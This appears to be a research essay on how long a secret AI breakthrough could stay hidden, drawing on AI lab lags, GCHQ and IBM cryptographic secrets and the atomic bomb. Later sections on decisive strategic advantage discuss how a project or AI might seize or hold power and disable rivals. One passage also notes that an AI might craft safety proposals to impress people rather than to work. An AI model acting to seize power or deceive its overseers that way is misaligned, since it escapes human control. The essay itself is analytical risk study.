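None of these lags is a secrecy duration. The lag starts when the leader releases a model, which may be long after the discovery, and it ends when the follower has built one, which is some time after the follower had the idea. If a single idea made the difference, the quantities are related like this:

**secrecy duration = time hidden before release + capability lag − rival's catch-up time**

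For OpenAI's reasoning method, the hidden time is at least ten months and the lag about four. Subtracting three months for catch-up, Epoch's rough figure for a new training run, means the secret lasted about 11 months. This estimate is generous, because DeepSeek would also have needed time for experiments before its final run. For a typical model of 2026, adding Mythos Preview's single hidden month to Epoch's average lag of four months and subtracting the same three months gives two months. These three numbers come from different models, and the result could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but it illustrates how little of a four-month lag may be due to competitors not knowing the method.

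An algorithm that needs little computing power would change most of these terms.

The main reason to think that today's lags are too long for such a case is that they partly reflect the cost of chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show why a gap can exist without any secrets. When training becomes more efficient, a given capability gets cheaper and more developers can afford it (the access effect), but the biggest spenders also get more from their larger budgets (the performance effect). Even if everyone has the same algorithms, the biggest spenders reach each new capability first, and others follow once the price has fallen far enough. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If an algorithm were already cheap to use when it was discovered, rivals would not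 have to wait for the price to fall.

Recent events also suggest this. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, had reportedly delayed releases as a result. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, partly for this reason, without any American company getting better at keeping secrets. However, access to chips doesn't fully determine the lag. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, took about a tenth of the computing power of GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index.

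A shortage of chips may help rivals find an efficient algorithm. Epoch AI argues that labs with little computing power have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while the richest labs prefer methods they trust because a failed training run costs them so much. The developers that now seem furthest behind could therefore be among the most likely to rediscover an efficient method.

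A rival would need much less data, as well as fewer chips, to build an efficient learner, so the part of the lag that comes from the open developers' worse training data would also shrink.

Distillation has the opposite effect. Buck believes that open-weight developers have used a lot of it, which would mean the capability gap understates how far behind their algorithms are. If he is right, current lags underestimate how long a new way of learning could stay secret, because distillation wouldn't pass it on. Tom's Hardware lists stronger defences against copying as another reason why the Chinese lag may grow. If it does, some of what looks like shared knowledge today may turn out to have come from training on other models' outputs.

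Delayed releases can also make the lags look shorter or longer than they were, depending on whether leaders or followers hold their models back longer. The lags leave out the months a leader spends with an unreleased model. OpenAI announced its second major reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024, but Epoch dates the version it tested to 16 April 2025. Followers' delays have the opposite effect, because a secret ends once a rival has the method, even if the rival hasn't released a model. Raschka warns that labs may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

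The lag of open-weight developers is easy to measure, but the inequality depends on whichever competitor catches up first, which is usually another frontier lab. On Epoch's scale, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models scoring between 155 and 156 on 5 February 2026. Google reached almost 157 two weeks later, and Meta reached 155 on 8 April. The four companies reached about the same level within nine weeks, while the best open models were months behind. For a lab whose main competitors are the other three, the open-model lag is therefore much too long an estimate of the time a rival needs to catch up.

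### What companies no longer publish

For most of the field's history, discoveries stayed secret only until the discoverers published them. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, for example, but the company has since become more careful about what it publishes. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts an Ars Technica article based on interviews with seven current and former Google DeepMind research scientists. They described a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They said researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One interviewee could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

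These accounts are anonymous, and DeepMind's written policy might differ. If the embargo is real, it suggests that somebody at the company thinks much of an idea's commercial value disappears within six months. It is hard to infer more, because an embargo applies to papers that will eventually be published. According to three former researchers, the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, so the best ideas may never reach the embargo stage.

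The record includes only secrets that have ended, so it makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. An idea that some lab has successfully hidden since 2022 would be missing. Buck suggests this may be happening with the methods frontier companies use to train their models to have a particular character, which outsiders know very little about. The record also misses ideas that moved quietly from one lab to another in a month, unless someone later talks about them, and this makes secrets look longer-lived. There is no good way to tell which effect is bigger.

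The o1 case has a related weakness. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's secret ended because the company chose to sell the product. If OpenAI had used the model only internally, the method might have stayed hidden for much longer than ten months. Or DeepSeek might have published the same method anyway in early 2025, and OpenAI would have kept the secret at most four months longer.

### Published estimates and a range

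Few people have quantified this, and Buck's estimate is the most explicit. He asks how far into the future he would have to see for that to be as useful to him as a job at a frontier AI company, with an employee's normal access to information. His median guess is 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked gave similar answers.

He argues that insiders learn only their own company's secrets and have to wait for everyone else's. Companies now release most new models soon after finishing them, so early access is less of an advantage than it was when OpenAI kept GPT-4 unreleased for seven months. He gives Chinchilla and the early reasoning work as examples of important algorithmic secrets, but he suspects that there are fewer now.

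The 2.5-month figure covers everything that would help Buck make AI safer, including how companies behave, and not just algorithmic secrets. He considers algorithms and architectures the least important part. The figure also applies to someone who hears a lot of gossip. Buck says researchers at frontier companies occasionally tell him things that seem to be important proprietary information. Someone outside that community would be further behind. An average over many small secrets can also be 2.5 months even if a few big ones last a year.

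He also expects competition to push the figure down for now. But he thinks that if one company pulls clearly ahead because its AI systems speed up its research, it will have less reason to release anything, and its lead in knowledge could grow. Two months of such research might also produce far more progress than two months do today.

For a new technique within today's language-model research, a capable rival probably has the idea after two months to a year, though the delay can also be zero, as it was for Chinchilla. The low end of the range comes from Buck's estimate and the rough calculation for 2026, and the high end from OpenAI's reasoning method. In the rate model of the previous section, medians of two months and a year correspond to total rates of about 4 and 0.7 a year, so the invented rate of 0.6 for a discoverer with nothing on sale was slightly optimistic.

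The low end of the range also applies fairly well to a wholly new method, because a compact idea leaks easily. A discoverer should still take seriously that a rival could have it within a couple of months.

A breakthrough in efficient general learning could stay secret for longer than past secrets in machine learning have. Language-model secrets are short-lived largely because several well-funded companies are working on almost the same problem with almost the same tools, and would soon have reached the result anyway. A method from a neglected line of brain research might have no such competitors. If the group that found it is also small and sells nothing, its secret could last for years.

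The four months between o1-preview and R1 are the best available guide to how long others would take to match a breakthrough after a convincing public sign of success. An efficient method could take less time to match, since it would not need a three-month training run. But it could also take longer, because DeepSeek made R1 by applying an additional kind of training to V3, a strong language model it had released in December 2024. Rivals trying to match a brain-like algorithm would have the hardware, but no half-finished system to start from and few people who understood the approach. A few months still seems more likely than a few years, because the whole industry would be looking for the same thing.

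## How long secret discoveries have lasted in other fields

The AI companies whose secrets lasted no more than about a year had rivals working on almost the same problem. Two older ideas in cryptography, each small enough to explain in a paragraph, stayed secret much longer. They date from a time when few people outside government studied the subject.

### Public-key cryptography

Before 1970 it seemed obvious that two people needed a shared secret key before they could exchange secure messages. Delivering those keys was a constant burden for armed forces. James Ellis, who worked at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had any incentive to look for a solution because one was "so clearly impossible". He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report that described how the person receiving a call could add noise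 to the line and later subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether the recipient could take part in ordinary encryption too, and he proved in a few minutes that it was possible in theory.

His January 1970 report relied on lookup tables far too large to build. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and gives the sender the product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can reverse this, but an eavesdropper who knows only N would have to factorize it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Two months later Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, wrote up a different scheme. He later thought of a simpler way for two people to agree on a key, but didn't write it up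 until August 1976.

By then outsiders had started to make the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. Their key exchange, published that November, was the same as Williamson's apart from one restriction on the numbers. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which is almost the same as Cocks's method. Ellis's idea had therefore stayed secret for six years and five months, and Cocks's for three years and four months. Nobody had leaked either one, and according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work.

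These dates come from GCHQ's own papers, which the agency kept secret until December 1997, but they seem reliable. Williamson's first paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, cites the two earlier reports with the same dates. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reports that experts believe the claims, and *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie accepted them too. He had first suspected something in the early 1980s, after hearing remarks by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. The rivals GCHQ cared about most may have learned the secret before 1976. Soviet cryptographers would hardly have announced the idea if they had found or stolen it.

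GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while outsiders took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's proposal to RSA. Ellis admits that his number theory was weak and that he had to leave the practical side to others. Because Diffie and Hellman published their proposal, any interested mathematician could read it and learn that a solution was worth finding.

GCHQ also did very little with its lead. In December 1977, when the idea was nearly eight years old and no longer secret, the agency was still considering possible applications. Meanwhile, outsiders came up with a family of schemes that nobody at GCHQ had thought of, based on the knapsack problem in mathematics, although these turned out to be weak. In terms of the inequality, GCHQ had barely begun the conversion despite years of secrecy.

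### Differential cryptanalysis

The other cryptographic secret was a way of breaking ciphers. Around 1974 a team at IBM was designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. DES mixes a message with a secret key over 16 rounds. In each round, pieces of the message pass through small tables called S-boxes, which are meant to hide any simple relation between input and output.

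An attacker who doesn't know the key can't follow a single message through these rounds. But the attacker can choose two messages that differ in a known way and follow the difference. The key changes both messages identically, so it cancels out:

**(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b**

Here *a* and *b* are corresponding pieces of the two messages, *k* is a piece of the key, and ⊕ marks the places where two strings of bits differ. The S-boxes produce some output differences more often than others. For one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs give the same output difference, where an even spread would give two. An attacker with enough pairs of messages can work out the key by following the most likely differences through many rounds.

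In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith revealed that he and the rest of the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis, which they called the "T attack", by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

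Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began to investigate the method in 1988. In 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990), dated 19 July, gave the explanation. The idea had therefore stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years, though other researchers had it two years before it was published. The preface to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) gives 18 years because it counts up to when Coppersmith spoke publicly.

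The full DES specification was public for most of this time, and researchers worked out several of the design rules from it. Many suspected that IBM and the NSA were hiding a weakness. Researchers published extensively on breaking DES, but none of them described the general method for more than a decade. So people can inspect a product without discovering the idea behind it. But the secret only made DES harder to break, so its users saw no sign of a breakthrough. A system that learned a new profession in a week would be much easier to notice.

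This case also provides a rough check on the leak rates from the conspiracy model. Coppersmith names ten developers, including himself, and mentions several consultants. If each of ten people had a 1% chance per year of giving the secret away, the secret would have had about a 25% chance of lasting 14 years. With 30 people, counting those at the NSA, the chance would have been under 2%. Either these people were less likely to leak it than the made-up 1% rate implies, or they were lucky, or the method reached another government and nobody found out.

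### The atomic bomb and other races

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. Key information about the bomb was already out before the American test, so the 49-month gap does not measure how long the secret lasted. German chemists had published the discovery of fission in January 1939. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima in August showed everyone that such a weapon worked, and the American government published a general account of the project the same month.

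The Soviet Union therefore spent almost all of the 49 months catching up. It had to find uranium, purify it, build reactors and extract plutonium. Its first plutonium production reactor started up in June 1948, and the test followed 14 months later. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Without it, the gap might have been five or six years, and most of that time would still have been spent building the industry.

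Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, cites the Soviet delay as a sign that a leading AI project could stay well ahead despite spies. The comparison works for a project whose rivals also need enormous data centres. But a learning algorithm that needs little computing power would require nothing like the uranium mines and reactors, so a rival with a spy in the right place could start the decisive training run within weeks. The rival might need longer if its researchers first had to learn how to make the method work, as Greenblatt expects, but that delay would depend on their skill rather than on industrial capacity.

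In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compares the race to build the bomb with other strategically important races. The dates below are for the first American and Soviet successes.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
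| Intercontinental missile, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under a month |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |

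The median gap is about a year, but some of these figures depend on what counts as a success. The Soviet fusion bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage design like the American one until November 1955. The first American in space made only a suborbital flight, nine months before an American reached orbit. Each follower also had a programme under way before the leader succeeded, so we can learn little about secrecy from the gaps. The gaps do suggest that when two governments want the same technology badly enough, the second to succeed is often only months behind, even when the hardware is difficult and expensive.

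### Ordinary companies

In a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how fast technical information reaches competitors. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the finished product or process worked within about a year.

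These firms weren't chosen for having kept a famous secret, so the survey is a better guide to the ordinary case than anything from cryptography. But its averages cover inventions of all sizes, most of which would not have attracted a foreign intelligence service. Having detailed information about an invention also doesn't guarantee the ability to copy it, though for a single compact idea it would nearly be enough. A year is also roughly the upper end of the range for recent secrets in machine learning.

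Selling a product can shorten the time a discovery stays secret. Thomas Hancock worked out his own process for vulcanizing rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. Kokotajlo recalls that England banned the export of its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs got the blueprints and expertise past customs. He argues that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project does. This seems right, but a learning algorithm is much easier to smuggle than a spinning machine.

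Even open knowledge can spread slowly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace how published ideas move through the American economy. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The lag includes the second firm's own research time, so it measures how long firms took to use an idea, not how long they took to learn of it. A rival with a strong motive would move faster, but many organizations would take years to act on a new idea even if they could read about it right away.

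### How often somebody else has the same idea

Both cryptographic secrets ended in independent rediscovery, so it matters how often this happens in general. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once the preconditions are in place. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* notes that most of the duplicates fell within the same decade. A decade is short by historical standards, but it would be long enough for nearly any plan that depends on a secret algorithm.

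A list of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out every discovery that only one person made. Merton (1963) also points out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. A discovery that two people made may have needed two searchers or two hundred. Merton therefore considered such discoveries inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had worked out properly. He warned that a solution may not be inevitable within a given period if too few people work on the problem.

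Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate of independent discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, nearly two thirds said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said this had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a confidential database before publication, two teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. Clancy infers that if the discoverer of a typical finding dropped it, the chance of someone else discovering it within 20 years would be less than 50%.

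Important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the same database drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers only major inventions, about 190 between 1800 and 1970. In 105 cases, at least two people had plausibly independent versions of the idea or made serious attempts at it, and in 72 cases, at least two succeeded or came close. Judging independence was often guesswork, and a second success could come years after the first. Even so, 72 cases is about 38% of the total, much higher than 2 or 3%.

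| Assumed chance of rediscovery per year | Median wait | Chance that nobody finds it in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, a typical paper | 27 years | 60% |
| 10%, Clancy's illustration for an important one | 6.6 years | 12% |

The 10% is an assumption, but Ellis's six years would fit it well. The rediscovery rate in the earlier example, 0.2 a year, is about twice as high.

All of these rates come from open science, where people usually stop working on a problem once they hear that somebody has solved it, which can't happen if the solution is secret. Research communities that lost contact with each other are a closer comparison. When the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, the two groups increasingly worked on different topics. Soviet and American mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck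 on one problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, when a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Isolation can therefore keep an idea from capable people for decades if nothing directs them towards it.

Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance only becomes clear afterwards. An efficient learning algorithm is hard to classify because everyone in AI knows the goal is important, but the line of research that leads to it may look like a dead end. While it does, the lower rate may be more accurate. Once rivals learn from a demonstration or a rumour where to look, neither rate applies, and the ten months from public-key cryptography to RSA are a better guide.

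### Why the long secrets lasted

The cases with enough detail to compare are these.

| Secret | First known | Who had it | How others got it | How long it stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of public-key encryption | January 1970 | GCHQ, later the NSA | Independent rediscovery, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Cocks's version of RSA | November 1973 | GCHQ, later the NSA | Independent rediscovery, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
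| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | IBM's DES team, the NSA | Independent rediscovery from 1988, published 1990 | 14 to 16 years |
| Design of the plutonium bomb | 1944 to 1945 | The Manhattan Project | Spies, by June 1945 | Months |

Few people were looking for public-key encryption, because most thought it impossible. But a lack of searchers alone doesn't explain the longest secret in the table, differential cryptanalysis, since many cryptographers attacked DES after 1977. They were using the wrong methods. Then, between 1988 and 1990, several researchers published part or all of the technique. Many of them were attacking a newer cipher called FEAL, which Biham and Shamir credit with motivating the first version of their attack. FEAL was weaker than DES, and small successes against it led to the general method. The risk of rediscovery rose steeply at the end of the 16 years, when somebody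 else's product gave researchers an easier problem to practise on.

Demand for public-key cryptography was also slow to develop. In 1970, hardly any businesses or private individuals needed to send encrypted messages to strangers, so nobody was offering large sums for it. An efficient learning algorithm would already have a market, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on a more expensive way of doing the same thing.

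GCHQ sold nothing that depended on its discovery, and outsiders could not see the important part of DES. The people involved also worked for organizations with long experience of keeping secrets. Ellis observes that most scientists try to publish first because an idea gains its value by spreading, while cryptographers gain most by keeping potential adversaries ignorant. Machine learning researchers come from the culture of publishing, so a discoverer would have to impose secrecy on people who had never worked under it.

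The Manhattan Project had guards, censorship and a war to justify them, but it was too large to keep the atomic bomb fully secret. It employed well over 100,000 people, and the few thousand at Los Alamos included several spies. If ten people could develop an algorithm, they would avoid that problem for as long as they didn't need help.

### Secrets that nobody has revealed

A list like this compiled in 1985 would have left out both cryptographic cases. Each became public only after outsiders had rediscovered the idea. This is what we should expect if, as Ellis writes, his profession normally reveals a secret only when continued secrecy no longer brings any benefit. A secret that no outsider has matched is still useful, so it stays hidden. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team knew of, he refused to say.

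Studying only the secrets that have come out can greatly understate how long secrets last. Suppose intelligence agencies made many secret discoveries in 2000, and each one still hidden had the same chance of coming out every year, so that half were public after 20 years. About 59% would be public by 2026. A historian who studied only those would find a median life of about ten years instead of 20, because the longest-lived secrets would be missing.

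The well-known cases are also biased in the other direction, toward secrets that lasted a long time. Writers tell the GCHQ story because six years is surprising, but nobody writes the history of a trade secret that a competitor learned after three weeks. Mansfield avoided this bias by surveying firms about their innovations in general.

### Which case is closest

Public-key cryptography is the closest match for a small team with a simple, neglected idea. The method was short, it needed no special materials, and experts had dismissed the goal as impossible. If nobody suspected such a team, three to six years of secrecy would be plausible, but the estimate should be shorter for AI because far more people work on it than worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and some of them are already trying to learn from the brain.

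Differential cryptanalysis is a good comparison only if the discoverer uses the algorithm where outsiders can't recognize its effects. A fund could trade on its predictions, for example, or an agency could use it to analyse intelligence it had already collected. The algorithm could then stay secret for sixteen years, as differential cryptanalysis did, but that is the extreme case in a small sample. That secrecy ended when researchers found easier problems that led to the same answer, and cheaper chips and better brain maps could similarly lead other researchers to a learning algorithm.

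Once the discoverer hires widely, talks to investors or sells something, Mansfield's figure of about a year becomes more realistic, and the secret may not last even that long. The atomic bomb project shows the risk from spies, but the four years between the first American and Soviet tests are a poor guide to how long a lead would last if rivals needed only the idea and some chips they already own.

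## How large an advantage would be decisive

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project can have this advantage without using it. Bostrom's example is the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to take over the world. A project that did use its advantage would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a dictatorship, a democracy or an AI.

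Bostrom thinks the United States may have had this advantage, or could have built it up. It could have enlarged its arsenal and threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann supported such a policy. Or it could have traded its monopoly for a stronger United Nations that controlled all nuclear weapons. The American government tried this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, but Stalin refused because the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

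Not everyone agrees that the United States had a decisive advantage in 1945. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on the book, one participant argued that the Soviet Union would probably have survived losing a few cities, since it had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, no small group of the people involved could easily have done so. If people still disagree about 1945, the discoverer of an algorithm could badly misjudge how large its own advantage is.

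Human groups also have reasons to hold back. States don't usually risk everything for a small chance of a huge gain, and conspirators have to fear each other. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 seize power, and then 35 of the 60 push out the other 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer to keep the old rules. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI that acts for itself to have fewer such inhibitions. He also thinks humans would be more tempted to seize power if they could disarm every other country without killing anyone.

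But an unused advantage doesn't last. In the inequality, the discoverer's time runs until rivals can no longer undo the result, and the American monopoly ended before the United States reached that point.

### Bostrom's argument for a single winner

Bostrom compares the usual lead in a strategically important technology, a few months to a few years, with the time it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If that transition takes only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will be making the transition at the same time, and perhaps none will ever be far enough ahead to dominate.

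Followers can normally catch up by copying, but Bostrom suggests this gets harder if they fall too far behind, just as a racing cyclist who drops back loses the shelter of the riders in front. A follower may no longer understand the leader's advances, or may lack the tools to use them. The leader may also get better at keeping secrets once AI systems do most of the work, because competitors can't hire or bribe them as they can disgruntled employees.

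One project can win even if its takeoff overlaps with a rival's. Suppose each project takes nine months to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader could use those months to disable its rival.

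This example assumes that the rival can't skip ahead. Bostrom writes that a project may need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it has been watching that approach closely. One member of Grace's reading group asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might depend on particular hardware. A compact algorithm that runs on ordinary graphics cards would remove most of the hardware problem, so a six-month lead would be much less safe after a leak.

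The argument's final step is that whoever controls the first superintelligence will probably have a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom lists six relevant abilities: improving its own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and economic production. He calls self-improvement, research or production a "superpower" only if the system substantially exceeds the rest of civilization combined at it. Superintelligence in Byrnes's sense only has to figure things out much better and faster than humans. A system could do that on ten chips and still get less done than the world's millions of scientists and engineers. To outdo them, it would need either a lot more hardware or ideas so good that the amount of work hardly mattered.

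Grace also notes that even an extremely capable AI doesn't give any one party a decisive advantage if many parties control copies of it. This objection is weaker for a secret system, because the discoverer controls every copy until it starts selling them.

Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that being much more powerful is enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and he counts all three wars as failures. The wars are relevant because an army that can destroy an opponent may still be unable to govern the country without greater losses than the winner will accept. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where a small group with stone-age tools has violently resisted every attempt at contact. The island is a poorer comparison, because no modern state has had much reason to conquer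 it.

### Goals that need less

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". That phrase covers several goals, some much harder to achieve than others.

| Goal | Who could prevent it | What must last after a rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| World domination | Any strong state or coalition | Control over every rival |
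| Victory over one state | That state and its allies | The peace terms |
| Control of one's own state | Officials, courts, the army, voters | Control of those institutions |
| Commercial dominance | Competitors and regulators | Customers, capital, legal protection |
| Time for safety work | Any rival that builds the system first | The results of the work |

Mateusz imagines a country that would be sure to win a war against several major powers together, but with sizable losses. It couldn't dictate terms to the world, but it could bargain from a much better position. A government might want no more than that, and a favourable treaty can outlast the technological lead that helped secure it.

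A group that wants to control its own state has fewer opponents, and it may already have legal ways to influence them. Its main difficulty is that it normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems that reliably followed orders could replace some of these people.

Commercial dominance is hard to combine with secrecy, because making money usually means selling something. Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's discussion, argues that a technology's usefulness grows with the scale of its use, so a small group usually sells or leases it to everyone else. Grace observes that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it for a power grab. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists some ways a commercial lead can reinforce itself. For example, a leading company attracts talent and investment,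 and can lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. Bostrom warns that it also attracts taxes, antitrust cases and expropriation. If rivals could eventually train an equally good system on cheap hardware, the company would have to spend its early profits on things that were harder to copy.

Safety work requires no conversion at all. The discoverer can use whatever time is left between finishing its own system and the arrival of a rival's:

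**time for safety work = secrecy duration + catch-up time − building time**

If the secret lasts 14 months, the rival then needs another three to catch up, and the discoverer takes 12 to build the system, the discoverer has a five-month lead. Byrnes expects that using such a lead for caution would gain months at best, and he doubts that the new system could do much of the safety research itself. He thinks that by the time it was good enough to help, turning it into superintelligence would be far easier than making it safe. It might also design its safety proposals to impress people rather than to work. He therefore wants researchers to prepare before the new method looks relevant to anyone.

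Once the team's months of lead are over, a less careful rival can still build the same system. Kokotajlo suggests that a project with a well-behaved AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects. Enforcing it on unwilling states would take enormous power, so a team that began with the most modest goal in the table might end up having to achieve something close to the most ambitious one.

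### Thirty years in the industrial era

Kokotajlo tries to estimate from history how big a lead would be decisive. He borrows the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the world of 1910. He also claims that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could keep defeating 30-year-old models until their own ammunition ran out.

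He reasons that if progress with advanced AI is 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. In 2019 he estimated at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would have a decisive advantage in such a future. He later withdrew part of his argument that a leader could maintain its lead, but still defends his estimate of how big the lead would have to be.

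Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and his comparisons are mostly about winning battles. Governing the defeated is harder, as the wars on Mateusz's list show. A country 30 years ahead also has better factories, fuel supplies and trained crews, while a secret algorithm gives its discoverer a lead in only one technology. For example, a company that took plans for a fighter plane from 1939 back to 1910 would still need to find someone who could make the engine.

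The assumed speed has some support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI that can replace human researchers to compress decades of progress into years or months, which is roughly Kokotajlo's range. But he assumes that everyone speeds up, whereas a secret system would at first speed up only the discoverer. If the discoverer's research runs *s* times as fast as the rest of the world's, it gains *s* − 1 years on everybody else in each calendar year. It therefore gets 30 years ahead after

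**30 / (s − 1) years**

This is 3.3 years at ten times normal speed and 0.3 years at a hundred times. The range is almost the same as Kokotajlo's, but his figure is the lead a project must already have over its nearest competitor. This one is the time the discoverer needs after its system starts to work, which is part of the conversion time.

In his review, Kokotajlo calls it a plausible conjecture that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress. He adds in the comments that he "guesstimated" the range and would love to see data on whether the years needed have fallen in step with the rising number of new ideas. His evidence is that a 30-year lead was probably not enough for most of history but became enough during the industrial era. This suggests that faster progress reduces the lead needed, but doesn't show by how much.

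The lead needed for a decisive advantage may even have grown since 1945, because some inventions help the weaker side more than the stronger one. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon 61 years after the United States did, twice the lag Kokotajlo considers decisive, yet its small arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous.

Physical work also limits how far the time can shrink. Suppose that 30 years of progress consist of 27 years of research and three years of building and testing. If research becomes 100 times faster but building only three times faster, the total is about 1.3 years instead of 0.3. Building would still take a year even if research were instant. This split is invented, and a superintelligence might design much faster ways to build things, but it would have to make the first new machines with existing ones. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review notes that software turns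 ideas into capabilities unusually easily, but that a strategic threat must eventually produce some capability outside software. The 0.3-year figure therefore seems too low for any plan that depends on new weapons or factories.

### Could a small group do it?

Christiano's main objection is that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technological advantage outweighs its lack of people and money. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Its work would then be worth $10 trillion, which he calls a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

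Another member of the reading group replied that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy, because it could concentrate on defeating armies or steal what others produced. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to get away with stealing everyone else's.

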